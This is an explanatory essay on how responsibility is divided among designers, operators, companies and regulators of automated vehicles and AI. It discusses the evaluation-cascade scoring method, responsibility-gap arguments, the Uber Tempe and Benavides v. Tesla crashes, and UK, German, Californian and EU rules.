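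There is even less research on regulators' abilities. According to Calvert and Zgonnikov, the experts at their workshop said that rules were often vague and that different regulators interpreted them differently. They also thought that manufacturers knew too little about traffic systems and driver training. Calvert and colleagues suggest that the people to whom a car's behaviour traces back could include the authorities who approve vehicles. Regulators would then have to understand the software they approve, which is hard when a company can change it every few weeks.

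### Scoring people with the evaluation cascade

To find such gaps before a crash, one needs a way to assess several people at once. The "evaluation cascade" is one attempt. It comes from work by Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*. Santoni de Sio and colleagues explain how it works. An assessor scores each person on a six-point scale, here taken to run from 0 to 5, for four aspects:

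- Operational control: how far the person operates the vehicle.
- Involvement: how far a human is involved in the system at all.
- Understanding: how well the person understands the system and can use it.
- Moral awareness: how well the person understands their own moral responsibility for it.

For each aspect, the assessor takes the highest score that anyone achieves. The reasoning is that if one person does something perfectly, it matters less whether others can do it too. The system's score for tracing is the lowest of these scores.

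Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe applying the scoring method to a car that either a human or its software can drive. The car scored 5 for operational control and 4 for involvement, but only 2 for understanding and 2 for moral awareness. Its final score was therefore 2 out of 5, the lowest of the four. The human or the software was clearly operating the car, but nobody sufficiently understood its effects or their own responsibility for them.

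The final score is the lowest of the four aspect scores, so the order of the aspects does not affect it and only shows where the score drops. Using the lowest score is sensible, because an average would let excellent steering make up for a complete lack of understanding. But it assumes that a 4 for operational control is comparable with a 4 for moral awareness, which is doubtful. The scores are also subjective, so two assessors might disagree. Five experts whom Verhagen and colleagues consulted found it useful to put numbers on tracing, but considered the cascade incomplete and dependent on context. They suggested that measuring performance and people's awareness of the situation could make parts of the assessment more objective.

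A more serious problem appears when different people achieve the highest scores. The scores in this example are invented and do not come from Calvert and colleagues:

| Aspect | Designer | Driver | Highest score | Lowest so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Involvement | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Understanding | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Moral awareness | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The system has a seemingly good score of 4 out of 5, but the driver and the designer each have a lowest score of 1. The driver operates the car and accepts responsibility for it but hardly understands it, while the designer understands it perfectly but has little sense of responsibility.

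Let *s*(*i*, *j*) be the score of person *i* on aspect *j*. The cascade calculates

*C* = min over *j* of [max over *i* of *s*(*i*, *j*)]

which means taking the best person for each aspect and then the lowest of those scores. To find out whether any one person does well on everything, one has to reverse the order:

*P* = max over *i* of [min over *j* of *s*(*i*, *j*)]

This finds the person whose lowest score is highest. In the example, *C* is 4 and *P* is 1.

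*P* can never be greater than *C*. The person whose lowest score is *P* scores at least *P* on every aspect, so the highest score for every aspect is also at least *P*. *C* is the lowest of those highest scores, so it must be at least *P* too. The two are equal if somebody's lowest score is as high as *C*. Otherwise, the cascade combines strengths that no single person has all of.

### Can understanding and responsibility be split?

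Santoni de Sio and colleagues state that tracing requires at least one person to have both sufficient technical expertise and moral awareness. The designer and driver in the example fail this requirement despite their score of 4, so the cascade is more lenient than the theory it is meant to apply. They resemble the weapon programmers and commanders described earlier, who between them had the knowledge and accepted the responsibility but still left a responsibility gap.

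Requiring one person to score well on everything would be too strict, however. Nobody at a taxi company both understands every line of the software and responds to queries from the taxis, and safety does not require anyone to. Operational control in particular can reasonably belong to someone other than the designer, as in aviation, where aircraft have long been safe with engineers and pilots who could not do each other's jobs.

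Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest a way between these extremes. To design for tracing, they ask that the various people along the chain be able to do their own tasks and be well aware of their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues similarly want anyone who makes a decision with moral implications to know at the time that they are responsible for it. On this view, people can divide the work, but each must understand the part they are responsible for.

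The scoring could reflect this by assessing tasks. For each task, one would take the lower of the responsible person's scores for understanding and moral awareness, and then find the task with the lowest result. Applied to the invented example, with one task added that nobody performs, this gives:

| Task | Who does it | Understanding | Moral awareness | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding where the car may drive itself | Designer | 5 | 2 | 2 |
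| Taking over at those limits | Driver | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Teaching drivers what the limits are | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result is 0, compared with 4 under the cascade. The lowest row is the gap the Dutch examiners described, where knowledge exists but nobody has the job of passing it on. An assessor could easily miss this task because it belongs to neither the designer nor the driver. Like the cascade, this method works only with a complete list.

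*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) argues that meaningful human control is a principle to guide design, not a final state to reach. Scores like these are likewise more useful for deciding what to repair next than as a certificate. Suppose the manufacturer appoints a capable and responsible trainer, who scores 4 on both measures and raises the driver's understanding to 4. The system's score then rises from 0 to 2. To raise it further, the designer would have to accept more responsibility for deciding where the car may drive itself, because more driver training would have no effect on the score.

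## Who is responsible when a failure crosses layers?

Suppose the invented car in the last example crashes before anyone appoints that trainer. The driver can say they didn't know the car's limits, and the designer can say that explaining them was someone else's job. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can fairly be blamed in cases like this. That is possible, but in two well-documented crashes several people and organisations shared the fault, and the harder problem was holding each of them accountable.

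### The argument for a responsibility gap

The argument has four steps:

1. A person is fairly to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and could have foreseen it.
2. A layered system divides control and knowledge among many people.
3. A harm can therefore occur that no single person had enough control to prevent and enough knowledge to foresee.
4. Nobody is fairly to blame for that harm.

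The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines that learn. If a machine's behaviour keeps changing after its release, its makers and users may be unable to predict or control it. Matthias thought society would therefore have to either do without such machines or accept harms for which no person is responsible.

But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that learning is not essential to the problem. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which many officials contribute to a decision and it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. A government department or a company can therefore produce a responsibility gap without any AI.

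AI increases the number of people and organisations involved in a system and makes it harder to trace what each of them did. A car crash may involve a driver, a carmaker, a software supplier, the company that trained part of the software, other drivers whose data was used in the training, and the agencies that set standards and license drivers. If all of them can avoid blame, they have less reason to be careful, and victims may find it harder to get compensation. People who are angry about the harm may also look for a scapegoat.

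### Do the premises hold?

Blame seems to require control and knowledge, but people can have both well before the harm occurs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. That manager cannot later plead that the particular crash was unpredictable, because managers accepted a duty to keep that kind of risk under control.

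This reply is weaker for engineers, who often have little say in whether the company releases a product. It also fails if nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm.

When people share control, each may still have enough to be responsible for a failure. Suppose two technicians each skip a check, and either check would have prevented a crash. Each had enough control to prevent it, so the second technician's carelessness does not halve the first's blame. Layers of oversight often work this way, since any one of them may be able to stop the danger.

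The premise is more convincing when a harm results from many contributions, each too small to make a noticeable difference. With pollution, for example, it would make little sense to hold each person legally liable for their share, but others can still criticise them for it. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes shared responsibility as a solution for opaque medical AI. But people who share a duty may each do less, as they did in the monitoring experiments described earlier, so sharing blame works best if each person also has a definite task.

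The argument concludes that nobody is responsible because no single person is, which leaves out organisations. A company's files may contain warnings that no employee has read together, and its management can change the product, the staffing and the training at once. The company can therefore meet the conditions for blame even if none of its employees does. Critics reply that a company has "no soul to blame and no body to kick", a phrase Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take from Peter Asaro. A rich company may treat a fine as a running cost, and blaming the company can shield the managers who made the decisions.

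Other philosophers accept the conclusion but do not find it troubling. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that society tolerates occasional bridge collapses when everyone took reasonable precautions. They would treat AI the same way, provided its designers make the risk as low as is technically feasible, both overall and for each person exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that this standard leaves too much to engineers. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying entirely on doctors' opinions of what counts as proper care. People disagree about what counts as reasonable care for a new kind of machine.

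### Four kinds of gap

So far "responsible" has meant "to blame". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which can have its own gap:

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for wrongdoing | A crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's actions to other people | A doctor cannot tell a patient why an AI system led to a diagnosis |
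| Public accountability | A public body explaining itself to a forum, in Bovens's sense | A contractor will not disclose why its software made mistakes about welfare benefits |
| Active responsibility | Working to prevent harm and promote shared values | A manager thinks only about a product's technical benefits |

Closing one gap in responsibility can leave others open. Software that explains its decisions might help a doctor talk to a patient. But an explanation that only a few specialists can understand, long after the event, does not help anyone prevent the harm. A compensation fund could pay an injured pedestrian even if nobody had explained the crash or changed the car. A conviction could settle a driver's culpability without requiring the agency that allowed the car on the road to defend its decision.

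Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose addressing all four by designing for meaningful human control. Tracking would mean looking beyond the operator for responsible people, and tracing would mean checking that those people can do what others expect of them. They call the proposal a sketch that needs further work. It is more useful for deciding whom to question and train than for settling how much blame each person deserves.

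### The moral crumple zone

According to the gap argument, too few people will take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, described a different danger, that the wrong person will take it. Her term for this is "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator is blamed for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

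The person nearest a failure is easy to blame because they were present, they usually had formal authority to intervene, and, as Rasmussen observed, investigators can almost always find a rule that someone at the front line broke. Someone blamed this way is a moral crumple zone only if they lacked a fair chance to prevent the harm.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

The fatal Uber crash mentioned earlier happened on the night of 18 March 2018, as Elaine Herzberg pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise the software. The final investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), slightly revised the times in early accounts of the crash:

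| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The classification changes repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle", then to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The software plans to steer round an unknown object partly in its lane |
| 1.2 | The software identifies an emergency and begins a one-second delay in braking |
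| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although the company knew about them. Uber trained its operators to look out for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely.

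Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software waited, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If braking within its limits could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

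The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, which Uber had set to switch off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre's track test also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo which system should have priority. The companies could have resolved these conflicts before the crash.

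Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the drive, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and prevent the crash. But it also called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people stop watching a machine closely because it rarely fails.

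Uber had reason to expect this. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on using phones and dismissed nine of them. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew of each car from two to one, partly to run more cars. The division had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission or submit a safety plan if they tested with a person on board.

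The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. These findings do not rank the parties by blame, because the NTSB does not assign fault. Federal law also bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

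### Who answered for the crash in Tempe?

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so they passed the case to Yavapai County. In March 2019 its chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Polk, 2019). The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that her office did not explain further. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019).

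Polk returned the case to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She was the only person criminally charged over the crash. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

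Both Vasquez and Uber can be blamed for this death, so it is a poor example of a responsibility gap. Vasquez could have prevented it by watching the road. Uber's managers knew that operators used their phones, yet chose to rely on one operator without the Volvo's automatic braking. Perhaps no single manager knew about every weakness, but between them they knew about them all. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that Arizona had made such tests possible to attract technology companies. They argue that both Uber and the state owed the victim's family and the public an explanation.

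The prosecutor may have had good reasons for clearing Uber, because criminal guilt requires much stronger proof than moral criticism and bad management is not necessarily a crime. But Polk gave no reasons, so outsiders cannot judge the decision. It formally settled the company's criminal liability but left a gap in public accountability, which the NTSB partly filled by publicly examining both the company and the state, although it could not punish either.

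The case only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because although Vasquez took all the criminal blame, she had a fair amount of control. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone else, to respond instantly. It would be unreasonable if her only cue had been an alert a fifth of a second before impact, but her job was to watch the road, and Herzberg had been in view for several seconds. It is more accurate to say that Vasquez was partly to blame and that Uber had put her in a job that people are known to do badly. Elish's idea is a good reason to look beyond the operator, but it does not automatically clear the operator of blame.

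Active responsibility improved at Uber but hardly at all in Arizona. Before it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber put a second person back in each car, began monitoring drivers' attention as they worked and set up a separate safety department. It also removed the braking delay. In a simulation of the crash, its newer software started to brake more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. Arizona suspended Uber's tests after the crash, but in November 2019 the NTSB found that other companies could still test there as Uber had.

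### Benavides v. Tesla

In a civil case over another crash, a jury divided responsibility between the driver and Tesla. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he was severely injured.

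In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). It found McGee primarily responsible. The award against Tesla had three parts:

| Award against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
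| Total | $242.6 million |

Punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter rather than compensate for a loss, make up 82% of what Tesla owes. The finding that Tesla was one-third responsible therefore explains only a small part of that amount.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. On 9 November it was still asking that court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal is pending.

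Benavides's estate and Angulo argue that Tesla misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was, and that defects in the car contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Business groups have supported Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would impose a duty to fit features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment (2026, *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that such awards encourage companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

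Tesla's argument is persuasive only if McGee's recklessness rules out a contribution from the company. In a layered system, the driver and the company can both contribute to a failure. McGee took his eyes off the road, and if Tesla gave him too much confidence in Autopilot, it made that more likely. The court may still find that Tesla is not legally liable for what he did, or that the punitive award is too large.

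If the verdict stands, it will be a practical answer to the gap argument. The jury could blame McGee for how he drove and Tesla for its product, and assign the company a percentage of the blame, without finding one person who had full control and full knowledge. The percentage is a judgement, though, and another jury might have chosen 20% or 50%. It also does not identify anyone inside Tesla who should have acted differently.

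Unlike an operator in a moral crumple zone, McGee did not absorb all the blame. A civil jury, as in Florida, can divide fault between parties, while a criminal court, as in Arizona, has to decide whether each defendant is guilty of a crime. The different outcomes therefore do not by themselves show that Florida was fairer.

### Should one party simply pay?

Tracing fault through the layers is slow. Vasquez pleaded guilty more than five years after Herzberg's death, and the Key Largo crash is still in the courts after more than seven years. An alternative is strict liability, under which a party must pay for certain harms whether or not it was at fault. A taxi company, for instance, could be liable for every injury its cars cause. It could compensate the victim first, then use its contracts to recover money from a supplier whose camera had failed.

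Supporters can point out that this arrangement also gives the company a reason to coordinate the layers. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and would prevent $5 million in injury damages. A company that expects to pay a third of the damages would save only about $1.7 million by fitting it, so leaving it out is cheaper. If the company has to pay for every injury, it would save the full $5 million, which is more than the safeguard costs. A court that looks for fault might also penalise the company for leaving the safeguard out, but only if the victim can prove it was careless.

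Strict liability would also stop companies from benefiting from ignorance. Under a fault rule, a company may be better off if its software designers never hear what its trainers know about jaywalkers. If it has to pay whether or not anyone was at fault, it has a strong reason to pass the information on. Because the victim's claim does not depend on proving fault, there is also less pressure to blame the operator.

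Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against treating liability rules as a complete solution. Deciding who pays does not settle who was responsible or how to prevent the next accident. A wealthy company may afford the damages more easily than the repair. Liability also depends on provable harm, so it does little about dangerous conduct that injures nobody. None of the Waymo taxis that passed school buses in Austin hit a child, so strict liability for injuries would have cost the company nothing.

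Making one party pay for all the damage can also give others less reason to take care. If Tesla had to pay for every crash on Autopilot, a driver like McGee would have less to lose by reaching for a phone, although he would still risk injury and prosecution. This matters less in a driverless taxi because the passenger has almost nothing to do with the driving.

Lawmakers must also choose the liable party carefully. A resolution of the European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic personhood", which could make an AI system itself liable. A penalty would not deter a machine, and unless its owners had to fund it properly, making it liable would shield them and leave the victim with nobody able to pay damages.

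Strict liability can work alongside the search for fault. The operating company could compensate victims promptly, while an independent investigator like the NTSB determines what went wrong in each layer and prosecutors deal with serious misconduct. For a driverless taxi, this seems better than making an injured pedestrian prove which layer failed. Where a driver still shares control, as McGee did, the case for dividing the cost according to fault is stronger, even though doing so takes longer.

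## How do laws divide duties among makers, operators and users?

A court like the one in Miami divides fault after a crash. Legislators can settle some of this beforehand by deciding who must keep an automated system safe, who must report its failures and who must compensate its victims. Britain, Germany and California have written such rules for driverless vehicles, and the European Union has written more general ones for AI. As of December 2026, several of the most important provisions are not yet in force.

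### Britain: a company in the driver's place

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* begins with a "self-driving test", which a vehicle passes if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally in specified places and circumstances. "Autonomously" means the vehicle's equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that is safe only while its driver watches the road therefore fails. The Act also reserves certain marketing terms for vehicles that ministers have authorised, so a company could not use them to sell a system that needs constant supervision.

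Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. If the vehicle does something that would be an offence if a human were driving, the transport secretary can order the company to prevent a repetition, make it compensate other road users, or fine it. A single traffic infraction is also legally enough to justify suspending the authorisation.

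A "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to drive but is letting the car drive itself, commits no offence if the car runs a red light. The immunity covers only the way the car is driven, so a drunk user-in-charge could still face prosecution. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, bad parking if the user then walks away, or cases where the user has tampered with the car to make it drive itself outside its authorised conditions.

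The user's immunity normally ends when the car has signalled them to take over and the time allowed has run out. The Act requires that time to be long enough for the user to prepare and take control, and the car must handle the situation safely if the user does not respond. If it fails to do so, the user remains immune for the result. This is a sensible response to the takeover experiments, in which some drivers needed more than 20 seconds, but the Act leaves the length of time to later rules.

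A journey without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator, which has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* lists keeping the vehicle roadworthy and dealing with breakdowns among the operator's tasks. Using a driverless vehicle without a licensed operator will be a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

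Most of this has not yet taken effect. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The consultation on ten draft principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government expects to make the remaining regulations by the second half of 2027. The main part in operation so far is a permit scheme for automated passenger services, which began on 15 May 2026. The power to impose civil sanctions for breaching a permit did not take effect at the same time, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*.

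London's first robotaxi service, run by Uber and the British company Wayve, began carrying paying passengers on 3 September under the older private-hire rules rather than the new scheme, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). A licensed driver must sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible even while the software is driving. For now, these drivers must both monitor the software and answer for its driving, an arrangement the Act was written to end.

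### Germany: the technical supervisor

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. The law divides duties among the manufacturer, the keeper (the person or company that runs the vehicle) and a "technical supervisor". The supervisor must be a human being and can remotely switch off the autonomous driving or approve a manoeuvre.

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and the car could pass it only by crossing a solid white line. Because this would break a traffic rule, the law requires the following steps:

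1. The car puts itself into a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping somewhere safe.
2. It proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor enough data to judge the situation.
3. The supervisor decides whether to approve the manoeuvre.
4. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car must refuse and stay in, or return to, a minimal risk condition.

The supervisor must also switch off the system when the car signals that this is necessary, respond to reports of faults, and contact the passengers promptly if the car has stopped itself. These duties begin with a signal from the car, so nobody has to watch it continuously.

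In practice, the Austin taxi lacked the fourth step. But a car that requests help because it cannot interpret a situation with enough confidence may also fail to recognise a dangerous reply. The German rule works best when the car has identified the hazard with high confidence and needs the supervisor only for permission to break a traffic rule.

The keeper must maintain the vehicle and make sure somebody carries out the supervisor's tasks. The manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the electronics against attack and offer training to the people who will operate the vehicle. An implementing regulation, reproduced by the online law reference Verkehrslexikon, provides for separate approval of the vehicle and of the area where it will run. Like ARC's site authorisation, this allows officials to accept a vehicle in general but reject it for a particular place.

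German law leaves more responsibility than British law with people who use automation from the driver's seat. Under the Road Traffic Act, as published by Haufe, someone who activates a highly automated driving function is still the driver, even when not steering. The driver may look away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over.

Bitkom, a trade association for digital companies, objects to some of the recurring duties. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), it argues that full inspections every 90 days and compulsory test drives are disproportionate because the vehicles continuously diagnose their own faults. Self-diagnosis is a poor substitute for inspection, because a fault in the car's electronics could also disable the software meant to find it, though 90 days may well be the wrong interval. Bitkom is more persuasive when it complains that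 keepers and supervisors must supply register entries that the authorities can look up themselves.

### California: permits and police notices

California puts most duties on one party, which it calls the manufacturer. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before applying to offer a commercial service. Each test phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 miles for heavy vehicles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

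In February 2026, Waymo's fleet drove 50,000 miles about every two hours. That distance is enough to expose common faults, but much too short to show how often a car would seriously injure someone. The evidence of safety therefore has to come mostly from the safety case.

When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, police also have no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an apparent violation has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must respond within 72 hours, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can also demand information about violations, risky behaviour or operation without a permit. Manufacturers must also report certain system failures, and the details depend on the type of permit.

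These notices matter mainly because they come from outside the company, unlike Cruise's reports and video. Several notices about the same manoeuvre might also reveal a fault shared by the whole fleet. But officers see only a small fraction of the driving, so the notices cannot replace the company's own reports.

Manufacturers are also responsible for remote staff. California's 2018 rules required companies that tested without a driver to train their remote operators and keep a communication link between them and the vehicle. The 2026 rules revise the requirements for remote operation and for dealing with emergency crews. A background paper from the California State Assembly groups these revisions with the police notices as one of three main changes. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* reports that manufacturers have had to maintain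 a dedicated emergency response arrangement since July.

Unlike Germany, California does not make one remote worker the legal supervisor of the car. Companies there therefore have less opportunity to shift their regulatory duties on to a worker, but no particular person has to accept the role of supervisor.

### The EU AI Act: providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act covers many kinds of software, but its detailed duties do not apply directly to cars, which fall under EU vehicle-approval law. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. It is easier to see how the Act divides duties in the hiring program described earlier, which scores recorded job interviews. The Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use.

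The software company is the "provider". Under Article 14, it must design the program so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the program can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may trust it too much;
- interpret its scores correctly;
- disregard or reverse a score;
- stop the program safely.

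The provider can build some of these measures into the software, such as a warning that poor sound has made a transcript unreliable. It can leave others to the employer if it identifies them before selling the software.

The employer is the "deployer". Article 26 requires it to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the program and keep any logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the program presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also report any serious incident to the provider immediately. The provider then generally has up to 15 days to report the incident to the authorities, or 10 if someone has died.

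This resembles the matching principle, since the overseer must have both authority and ability. But the Act doesn't limit how many applicants one person may review or set a minimum time for each. A manager with 300 scores to check in one morning might be well trained and authorised, yet have no realistic chance of finding the errors. An on-screen reminder like the ineffective one in Skitka's experiment could also easily be enough to formally satisfy the requirement about excessive trust.

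Under Article 25, a deployer or another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants could fall into the third category. It would then have to meet Article 14 and the provider's other duties for a model it did not train. The Act requires the original provider to cooperate by supplying information and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a restriction takes on the whole duty without a right to that help. This is a reasonable penalty for the employer, but it does not help the applicants.

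None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as recruitment, education and migration | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
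| AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Even after these dates, the rules will generally not cover a system already on the market until somebody significantly changes its design. The amendments also weaken a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Companies now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding, although Article 26 still contains the stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems.

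### Who pays for a defect?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can be liable for a defect introduced by its own update, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer.

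The directive also helps victims who lack information. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue over carelessness, such as that of an employer who kept using a hiring program after warnings that it was unfair. In some cases, courts would have presumed that the carelessness caused the program's harmful result. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022, said in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Victims of poor oversight therefore still depend on national law, which differs between countries. EU law now does more to help someone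 sue the maker of a defective system than to help them sue a company that supervised a sound one badly.

### One crash under two laws

Suppose a driverless taxi stops at a zebra crossing and sends a remote agent a query about whether the crossing is clear. The agent wrongly answers that it is, and the taxi drives on and injures a pedestrian. The table compares the main duties in Germany with those that will apply in Britain once the 2024 Act is fully in force.

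| Duty | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the crash | The self-driving entity keeps the car safe and lawful, and the licensed operator detects and deals with problems on the journey | The manufacturer builds a car that refuses dangerous manoeuvres, the keeper maintains it, and the supervisor judges the situation |
| Record and report it | Both companies supply the information that regulations require, and police and councils may have to report what they know | The keeper stores data about the crash and the supervisor's intervention, which the authorities can obtain |
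| Compensate the pedestrian | The car's insurer pays, then can claim from whoever was responsible | The keeper is liable without fault, normally through insurance, and a careless supervisor can be liable too |

In both countries, the pedestrian can claim without first proving which layer failed. According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, British victims will rely on insurers' duties under a 2018 law. The transport secretary can also order a company to compensate road users for loss, damage or annoyance.

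The two laws treat the agent differently. In Britain, the agent works for the licensed operator, which has the duty to deal with problems. The self-driving entity avoids penalties for the traffic infraction only if the operator's breach of a licensing requirement "wholly caused" the infraction. That would be hard to show here, because the car had its own view of the crossing and still accepted the answer. If one company is both the self-driving entity and the operator, as a taxi firm might be, the exception hardly matters.

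In Germany, if the agent was the technical supervisor, the duty to assess the manoeuvre fell on the agent. This makes clear who should have looked at the crossing, but it also puts an individual close to Elish's moral crumple zone. The law gives the supervisor some financial protection by requiring the keeper to insure them, and the keeper is liable in any case. A court would still have to consider whether the picture was clear and whether the agent had enough time.

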